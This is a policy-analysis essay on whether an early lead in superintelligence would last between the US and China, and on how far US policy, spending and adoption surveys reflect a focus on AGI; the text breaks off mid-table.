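Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first project to build superintelligence could gain a lasting lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the contest between the United States and China in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he says he thinks a country with a billion AI scientists, each smarter than any human scientist, could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. His example of what such a lead would mean in war is the Gulf War of 1991, when he says the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

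Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a country an overwhelming military advantage. He expects this to hold even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles on the ground. If AI improves itself very quickly, he thinks a lead of months might be enough, since an AI with superhuman hacking skills could shut down a rival's forces before the leading country had built any new weapons.

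An essay in the newsletter of Palladium, a political magazine, suggests why the lead might last even if the leader chose not to attack. The advantages from atomic weapons and stealth aircraft faded, but an AI that improves itself might extend its owner's lead over time. The owner could also use it for cyberattacks that stop other countries from training their own models.

Tom Davidson makes the best recent case for a lasting lead in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), arguing that a country could gain one without attacking its rivals. Two economies growing at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. After AGI, however, growth might keep accelerating. The country further along that path would then always be growing faster than the others and would pull away from them. According to Forethought, the leading country could eventually produce more than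 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to do so.

A comment in LessWrong's discussion of Davidson's essay says that a head start of years would definitely be enough, and that months might be, as long as nobody attacks or blockades the leader. The discussion also includes the argument that spies and departing employees work at human speed, so if a country's AI does years of research in a month, the secrets they take will soon be out of date.

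### How far behind China is

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI range from about two months to seven. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the gap between the two countries' best models was once put at 12 to 14 months and had narrowed to two or three by the spring of 2026. He doesn't say how the gap was measured. Epoch AI, using its capabilities index, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023.

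Comparing closed and open models is now nearly the same as comparing American and Chinese ones. Most leading American companies keep their models closed, while the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, scores them on a different scale from Epoch's. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, it gave the two best closed models 53 points on 7 September 2026. About two weeks later, SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its new open model, about 7 points lower. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same week, and its score of 58 widened the gap to about 12 points.

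The estimates therefore disagree partly because companies release models in jumps. A three-year average smooths out the jumps, while a snapshot depends on who released a model last. The choice of test also matters. Graylin says in CFR's podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that Chinese models come within 2 or 3% of American ones on benchmarks. But when every good model scores above 90%, a gap that small can hide a large difference on harder work. He also points out that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, were Chinese in April 2026. He puts their price at about a tenth of their American rivals', so their popularity is better evidence of low prices than of ability.

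All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, which were a major factor in METR's report on Anthropic. If Chinese companies release their best models sooner than American companies do, the real gap is larger than the public one, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

### What a four-month lag is worth

If the leader speeds up, a follower can fall further behind in ability even if it stays the same number of months behind. Scores on Epoch's index have recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lag is about 5 points. If the leader's pace doubled to 30 points a year, the same lag would be 10 points.

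Whether the follower also falls behind in time depends on its own pace. Suppose the leader's pace doubles today, when the follower is 5 points behind. The lag in the table is the time since the leader was at the follower's level.

| What the follower does | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old pace of 15 points a year | 20 points, or 8 months | 35 points, or 14 months |
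| Repeats the leader's progress four months later | 10 points, or 4 months | 10 points, or 4 months |

Self-improvement could make the difference much larger. In the most explosive row of the growth law, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 0.84 times as long as the one before. A follower that makes the same progress four months later starts out half as capable as the leader. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, the follower is still four months behind but has completed only a little over six doublings, so the leader is about 13 times as capable.

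The value of the lead then depends on what the leader can do in four months. Aschenbrenner's own figures support a less alarming conclusion than the one he draws. He assumes a century of progress in a decade, or ten years of progress per year, so a four-month lead would put the leader's weapons about three years ahead. To match the coalition's advantage over Iraq, the leader would need a lead of two or three years. It would also need time to manufacture the weapons it designed. A lead of months could be decisive only if progress were several times faster than he assumes, or if hacking alone were enough.

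Graylin doubts that armies could use a lead of months. A commercial model can take over a year to get the accreditation the Pentagon requires for national security work, and he cites reports that the United States planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model. A government that believed it had a decisive weapon would probably skip accreditation. But Graylin thinks it would then have to use the weapon untested, in an all-out first strike on China, and that China's response would be devastating.

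### What rivals can copy

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that when the leading country goes faster, it often helps the country behind. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. Every competitor still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Companies also use distillation, training one model on another's answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Sharper* (2026), a digest from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes distillation as one way for Chinese developers to get around their shortage of chips.

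Distillation can bring a follower close to the model it copies, but is a poor way to surpass it. OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, by the time DeepSeek published its competitor to o1. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote METR's analysis of feedback loops, gives a better argument that a follower could overtake the leader. In Whitfill's example, GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop the earlier models. A self-improving AI would therefore help anyone who could use it, including the leader's rivals.

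The obvious defence is to keep the best model inside the company. Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos from the public because it considered the model too dangerous, which shows that an American company can hold a model back for a while. But a company that doesn't sell access to its best model has less money for chips, and the model can still be stolen. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that laboratory security was so weak that China could steal the key algorithms, or even the finished weights, and start its own intelligence explosion. His case for a lasting American lead might be weaker if security didn't improve.

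Arbel and Tokson note that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Both technologies depend on factories, enormous investment and manufacturing skill that nobody can learn from a paper. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its ideas spread easily. But AI also needs chips, and stealing a model does not provide the data centres to run a billion copies of it. Colin Kahl estimates that the US has roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%.

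Graylin replies that chips have not held China back much. He says a Chinese food delivery company recently used 50,000 Huawei chips to train a model a few months behind the American frontier. That shows that a follower can train a good model with fewer or worse chips. But running enough copies to do most of a country's research would take far more chips, so the American advantage in chips should matter more there.

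### Whether the best model decides who is ahead

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies widely through their economies over several decades, rather than by inventing the leading technology and collecting the profits. This depends more on a broad supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant laboratories. Germany led in much of the science behind the new industries of the late nineteenth century, but it was the United States that overtook Britain. Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips in the 1980s, but the United States kept its overall lead by putting computers to wider use.

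Electricity and the combustion engine, Horowitz and Kahn's examples, are weak evidence that spreading a technology decides which country is ahead. The United States passed Britain in output per head around the turn of the twentieth century, when few factories had switched to electric motors and hardly anyone owned a car. Both technologies spread too late to explain the change, and Ding gives more of the credit to machine tools and the engineers who knew how to use them.

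Ding studies only a few cases, and in all of them people had to learn a technology before it could spread. An AI that can do an engineer's work might supply much of the skilled labour that earlier technologies lacked at first. His theory also concerns economic power over decades, so it cannot rule out a lead that a country uses within months.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, reaches a similar view by looking at demand. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, he compares frontier models to cars whose top speed rises from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. Racing drivers care about the difference, but everyone else could manage with 100. He expects the best model to matter to a shrinking share of users, mainly in cybersecurity and some advanced research.

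This is a good argument against expecting the leader to dominate the AI market, but a weak one against Aschenbrenner, because his case depends on hacking and research. A country could lose most of the world's customers to cheaper Chinese models and still have the only model that can break into any military network.

Kahl (2026), in *The Myth of the AI Race*, expects neither the United States nor China to win outright. He divides the competition into four areas: the best models, computing infrastructure, influence over which technology the world uses, and integration of AI into machines such as robots and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He thinks the most plausible outcome is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which American companies lead in advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models abroad and put AI into factories and vehicles.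 This is a more cautious claim than the subtitle in Foreign Affairs, that neither country *can* achieve true dominance. Kahl describes the competition as of January 2026. Someone who expects superintelligence would say that a country could use it to win in all four areas at once, by having it design better robots and cheaper chips.

Jacob Stokes addresses AGI more directly than Kahl does in that essay. His *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS in August 2026, offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. CNAS notes that analysts have studied this question less rigorously than the possibility of achieving AGI.

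### Would rivals wait?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that rivals would not allow one country to pull ahead. Wang had taken out his newspaper advertisement about winning the AI war six weeks earlier. They expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, first with espionage and cyberattacks on training runs and, if those fail, with physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the threat of sabotage already restrains the great powers.

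This works only if rivals notice the bid in time. Satellites can spot a missile silo, but an AI improving its own algorithms inside an existing data centre looks much like one answering customers' questions. There may also be no clear moment to act, because each new model is only somewhat better than the last. Bombing a data centre on American soil could start a nuclear war, so a threat to do it is hard to believe unless the attacker thinks waiting would be worse. Stealing the model would usually be safer for a rival than bombing the data centre.

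The sabotage argument also assumes much of what Aschenbrenner says. A government would take such risks only if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that a rival's lead might be permanent. Arbel and Tokson argue that treating AI as a race can create one, because each side sees the other's spending as a threat and responds to it. They also warn that a country that feared losing its defences might strike first with the weapons it already has. If they are right, racing could seriously harm a country even if there was never a lasting lead to win.

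### The assumptions that decide it

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, tests both sides' assumptions in one economic model. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and hardware. Copying shrinks the gaps, but they can widen if better AI speeds up AI research, wider use produces lessons that improve the AI, or higher income pays for more chips. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

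The lead faded in only about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Sytsma makes clear that these shares are not probabilities, and how he chose the parameter values explains much of the result. One parameter determines whether a technological lead shrinks through copying or reinforces itself. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs assumed from the start that the lead reinforces itself.

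Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a self-feeding lead. Given how he drew the values, that is nearly 80% of all the runs with such a lead. The other 82 were about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs without one. By contrast, lengthening the initial head start from three months to two years made almost no difference to how often the lead faded, although it made the gaps larger when they opened.

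The same assumption determines how long rivals have to respond. In Sytsma's model, once the leader's income was five times the follower's, the follower could restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its research. Strong measures prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without a self-feeding lead but in only 12% of the cases with one. Even with a self-feeding lead, the gap took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold, far longer than the months Aschenbrenner has in mind. The model leaves out war and assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that its owners can control it.

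Nearly all of the other 82 runs depended on hardware. The leader used its higher income to buy more chips, ran more AI on them, and earned still more. In a newsletter post on the report, Sytsma writes that countries would not necessarily become evenly matched even if all of them could build frontier models. This weakens the argument that copying would erode a lead, because a follower that copies every model may still lack the chips and businesses to use them. It also means a country could gain a lasting economic lead through adoption, without superintelligence.

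A lead in superintelligence would therefore last if AI speeds up its own development for a long time and rivals can't use or steal the leader's models during that time. If progress is steady, a lag of a few months leaves only a small gap in capability, and a decisive military advantage is unlikely. If progress accelerates sharply but rivals can copy each advance quickly, the follower stays months behind. The main danger in those months is that the leader may be tempted to use its advantage before it disappears.

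METR's November finding makes a fast takeoff somewhat more likely. To know whether the United States is gaining a lasting lead, Washington would also need to know whether progress inside Chinese laboratories has sped up. Washington has more influence over whether those laboratories copy American work. Better security at American laboratories would do more to preserve a lead than a slightly faster pace that China can match a few months later.

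## How far has US government policy been built around AGI?

A government can build policy on the belief that the first country to build superintelligence will keep its lead, whether or not that belief is true. Horowitz and Kahn think Washington is in danger of doing so. Their evidence was a senator's remark, a bill and a commission's proposal, none of which was binding or cost any money. So it makes sense to separate what officials have said about AGI from the rules they have made and the money they have spent.

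A policy measure is built around AGI if it would make little sense to an official who expected no AGI for 30 years. Very few US measures since 2021 meet this test, and those that do either had little funding or never took effect.

### Chip controls and the reasons for them

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that the United States was not ready for Chinese competition in AI. It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer credits the commission with lasting influence on policy and on who carried that policy out. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them.

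Officials publicly justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses, and neither reason depends on expecting AGI. Transformer argues that fear of AGI was also part of the motive, and that this fear grew after ChatGPT's release, when many people in Washington came to think that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance.

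The evidence for that motive is mostly indirect. Several of the people behind the controls had overlapped at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office, and one of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. These careers are weak evidence, since Kahn, who criticises the AGI race, works at the same Georgetown centre. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff "came back to China", but an official can be preoccupied with China while thinking only of ordinary military AI.

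Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI came closer to addressing AGI. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, more than any model was then known to have used. But it treated very capable models as a danger to monitor, and also told agencies to appoint chief AI officers and find uses for the technology. Horowitz and Kahn object mainly to racing towards AGI, and a government can take AGI seriously without doing that.

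In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that limited chip sales to most of the world and, for the first time, controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Controlling weights makes most sense if the main thing to protect is the model itself, so this is probably the closest the US has come to writing a binding rule around AGI. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and his Commerce Department dropped the export rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with it.

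### The Manhattan Project proposal

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the plainest call for a race. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The second part of that definition is much closer to superintelligence than the first, so the commission set two different goals for the race.

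It was also vague about method. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the United States had to be the first mover and that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies. The commission left the rest to the executive branch. An AGI programme run through contracts would have brought AI companies a great deal of federal business. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces. He later became an under secretary of state.

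The main laws and orders of the next two years contain no such programme. The closest in wording is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It aims to use AI, federal data and the Energy Department's supercomputers for scientific discovery, which would be worth doing even if AGI never came.

### The 2025 Action Plan and agency use

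Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. But the plan defines winning differently from the commission. Transformer describes the plan's goal as victory through diffusion, in which as many countries as possible use American chips, software and standards. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

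The plan groups its recommendations under 30 headings. Sorted by purpose, they come out roughly like this:

| Purpose | Headings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Getting people to use AI | 7 | Adoption in business, in government and in the Pentagon; worker training; exports to allies |
| Building infrastructure | 5 | Permits for data centres, the power grid, chip factories |
| Research on AI and its inputs | 5 | Open models, scientific datasets, methods of evaluation |
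| Security and controls | 10 | Export control enforcement, cybersecurity, biosecurity |
| Deregulation and legal questions | 3 | Removing red tape, faked evidence in court |

Several headings could go in another row, and headings don't show how much money each policy gets. Still, none of the 30 mentions AGI or superintelligence. The infrastructure measures would help a company that wanted to build AGI, but they would also help a hospital's cloud provider.

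Other 2025 measures were entirely about using AI. In April the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued one memorandum telling agencies to remove obstacles to AI and large agencies to publish a strategy for using it, and another on how to buy it. In August the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged for agencies to get OpenAI's and Anthropic's products for $1 for a year, and Google's for less.

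The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offered Google's Gemini to about three million military, civilian and contract staff. These companies are among those trying to build AGI, but the Pentagon was buying their current products.

The government had already begun accepting the companies' cheap offers when Horowitz and Kahn called for agencies to do so in September 2025. Their stronger complaint was about old computer systems and scattered data, which a $1 subscription does not fix.

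### The Pentagon's AGI committee

One Senate bill was built around AGI. It would have put the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge of a committee with AGI in its name. Horowitz and Kahn mention the bill, and the bill tracker Congress Docket lists it.

The proposal became law under a different name on 18 December 2025, as part of the annual defence bill. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that House and Senate negotiators had settled on an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". According to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, the secretary of defence had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and it must meet every quarter. It must assess where AI is going and what adversaries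 are doing, but also develop policies for adopting AI.

The committee's job still includes planning for AGI, though Lawfare points out that Congress left the term undefined. Its members are senior officials who already have other jobs. The two sections just before the committee's in the same law are plainly about present AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, one requires the Pentagon to set common standards for testing and buying AI models, and the other requires it to build sandboxes, isolated computing environments where staff can train models and experiment with them. The law also requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by other states, which is useful whether or not AGI is near.

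A committee that meets four times a year to think about AGI seems a reasonable precaution rather than a fixation, given that even cautious forecasters put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10% or more.

### Advanced chips for China

The Trump administration's approval of chip sales to China is very hard to explain if it believed that AGI was near and that computing power would decide who kept the lead. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The total is more than 17 times the number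 of chips that the food delivery company in Graylin's example used.

Sacks defends allowing such sales by arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a stronger motive to make its own. That kind of dependence takes years to build, so his argument makes sense for someone who expects a long contest, but acting on it would be reckless for someone who expected superintelligence in 2027.

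None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since said that it halted H200 shipments to China. Policy then began to tighten. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. Leaders of both parties in the House also supported adding chip restrictions to the next defence bill, and one proposal being circulated would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Lau and colleagues write that this effort gained momentum from a scandal over Huang's relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. That suspicion could alarm members of Congress whatever their views on AGI.

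### "Super Intelligence"

The most striking evidence for an AGI fixation is the title of an executive order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" wherever the law allows.

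However, the order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. The definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so it includes a program that predicts which tax returns are worth auditing.

Trump said he changed the name because of how the old one sounds. A week earlier, he had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times says the change is an attempt to improve public opinion of AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of people wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

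After this order, federal language is almost useless as evidence of what officials expect. Agencies' use of the word "superintelligence" will jump in late 2026, mostly because of the order. The Justice Department, for instance, announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. The law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's work as coordinating prosecutions and lawsuits that involve AI, including fraud and misuse by foreign states. The task force also takes over the work of an Artificial Intelligence Task Force that the department had announced in January.

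On the day of the order, the White House launched America.gov, where people can ask questions about government services in plain language. The site runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and the administration expects to add passport renewal and Medicare enrolment. The White House also described the site as Super Intelligence. Horowitz and Kahn had asked for this sort of visible public use of AI, but they wanted officials to talk less about superintelligence.

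### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the same day, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS describes a one-page document that asks each company for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. It creates no enforceable federal requirement. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) also describes it as voluntary, and notes that it does not rule out later regulation. The Accord responds to fears about very powerful systems, but none of the four measures would make such systems arrive sooner.

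Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton used the language of a race, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. In Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, he says the aim is to make sure "we stay the leaders in superintelligence". The government now uses "superintelligence" for all AI, so the quote doesn't show whether he means AGI.

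The force's duties are modest. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. It will also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents. Officials told the Journal that the government will continue to rely mainly on industry to manage risk. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force is not a research laboratory and will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and a member of the force, had just criticised AI leaders' warnings of existential risk as alarmist.

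By early December 2026 these initiatives had produced very little that anyone could assess. Administration officials met the Accord's signatories on 3 December and set dates for the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists those dates.

| What is due | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft legal definition of "Super Intelligence" | 28 November 2026 | Overdue unless delivered privately |
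| Companies' internal safety teams and external auditors | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Companies' minimum standards for internal controls, and first board reviews | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Pentagon committee's report to Congress | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Super Intelligence Force's report | About 1 February 2027 | Not yet due |

The September order asks for a definition that reflects the abilities of today's frontier systems, and for an assessment of whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. A narrow definition could for the first time give American law a category for systems far beyond ordinary software. The draft goes to the president, so his science adviser could have submitted it without an announcement. On the day it was due, Trump complained about a Fox News presenter who had said "artificial" on air. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*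 reports his claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term "Super Intelligence" mandatory.

The new Congress may do more. Democrats won both houses in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is revising a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits. The proposal would meet the 30-year test, because someone who thought recursive self-improvement was decades away would see little need to audit it now. Like Biden's order, it would have the government monitor AGI development rather than take part in it. AP expects any such legislation to have difficulty passing.

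### Who promoted the race

Companies have invoked a race with China for years, usually to get something specific. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of data, he told them that restrictions on facial recognition would leave the United States behind China. Palantir and Scale AI warned of Chinese military AI while pressing for a bigger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large defence contracts in that period.

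AI companies and investors also used the same argument against regulation. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times in its submission to the 2025 Action Plan, using it to support proposals ranging from data centres to looser copyright rules. A political fund that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched in 2025 raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry.

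The effect of this lobbying is much harder to show. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. The Pentagon might have raised its AI spending anyway, because the war in Ukraine had shown what drones and software could do. The Action Plan adopted much of what the companies wanted, but the administration already agreed with them, and several of its officials came from the same companies.

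The companies also disagreed about chip controls. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued for tighter controls so that China could not build powerful AI first. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Both appealed to the AI race. The Biden administration's policy was close to Anthropic's position and the Trump administration's was close to Nvidia's, so the race framing alone can't explain what either administration did. Both administrations mostly used it to present policies that had other supporters.

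Campaigners who fear AGI also influenced policy. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks, funded the Georgetown centre and RAND, and supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this. These groups were far more concerned with AGI than most of the corporate lobbyists, who nearly always talked about China.

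### Public and private money

The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for the broader category of autonomy, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Civilian agencies were spending roughly $3 billion a year on AI research by the middle of the decade. There is no comparable total for what agencies spend on using AI, and the budget understates federal adoption, because most of that spending is inside ordinary software budgets and some of the best-known products were nearly free.

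Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). All the federal sums above, including those for drones, come to less than 3% of that. The years don't quite match, but even ten times the Pentagon's autonomy request would be less than a fifth of the four firms' planned spending. Not all of the $725 billion is for AGI, since it includes Amazon's warehouses, and many of the new data centres will run models that customers already use.

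The government supports this private spending in ways that don't appear in an AI budget. Under the tax law of July 2025, a company can deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year instead of spreading it over about six years. At a 21% tax rate and an 8% interest rate, the earlier deduction is worth about $2.60 on every $100 of servers. If $300 billion of the firms' spending went to qualifying equipment, the benefit would be nearly $8 billion for one year's purchases, more than twice the civilian AI research budget. But Congress gave the same deduction to companies that buy tractors and delivery vans, and it would have passed the law regardless of AGI.

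Faster permits for data centres and power lines also help, as does the administration's opposition to state AI laws. These policies make the companies' work cheaper and quicker, but they don't set the companies' aims. The pursuit of AGI in the United States is overwhelmingly a private project. Public policy supports it, mostly for reasons of trade, jobs and rivalry with China that would still apply if AGI were 30 years away.

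## Does the pursuit of AGI crowd out the use of AI in the United States?

Since private companies pay for most of the pursuit of AGI, any cost to adoption should appear mainly in the markets for money, electricity, chips and skilled people, and only partly in federal budgets. People who say that AGI crowds out adoption may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- **Displacement** means that a dollar, a megawatt or an engineer goes to frontier work when it would otherwise have gone to putting AI to use. To show this, someone has to find a shortage that adopters face, trace it to frontier demand, and find adopters who gave up or waited because of it.
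- **Neglect** means that adoption would gain from attention it doesn't get. The evidence would be firms or agencies that could benefit from AI but lack something a government could supply. Neglect can exist even if nobody is pursuing AGI, so blaming AGI for it takes a further step.
- **Misdirection** means that people judge AI programmes by how strong the model is, when they should ask how useful the result is. The evidence would be projects that had a capable model and still failed because nobody had picked a suitable problem for it.

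Most of the problems Horowitz and Kahn describe, such as untrained staff and scattered data, would count as neglect, although their warning about the "expense" of pursuing AGI sounds like displacement.

### How widely Americans use AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best source on AI use by American firms. The bureau divides about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and questions one group every two weeks. Since November 2025 it has asked whether a firm used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the results, shows the share rising from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a range of 17% to 20% from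 mid-December to early May.

Each group of firms is surveyed again after 12 weeks, and comparing a group with itself is fairer than comparing one survey with the next. One group answered in the surveys ending on 25 January, 19 April, 12 July and 4 October, and its adoption rates were 18.9%, 19.8%, 21.5% and 24.6%, which are gains of 0.9, 1.7 and 3.1 percentage points. Adoption sped up in the same year that the four biggest technology companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77%. That counts against the strongest form of displacement, in which frontier spending deprives adoption of the resources it needs, though adoption might have grown even faster without that spending.

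Older figures aren't directly comparable with newer ones because, until November 2025, the survey asked only about using AI to produce goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows that about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees said yes to the old question in September 2025, and around 30% said yes to the new one by February. Readers unaware of the change could mistake this increase for a boom in AI use. By October, the average for these large firms was 40.7%, compared with 21.1% for firms with five to nine employees.

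Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but that these firms were larger than average and employed 32% of workers. Most used AI narrowly, with 57% using it in three or fewer business functions, usually sales and marketing, strategy or IT. Employees used it mainly for writing. Bonney and colleagues disclose that only about one business in ten answered this part of the survey, so the results could be skewed if firms interested in AI were more likely to reply.

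Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* relays McKinsey's latest survey, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of people who had taken a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses.

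| Survey | Who answered | Use AI | Depth or effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
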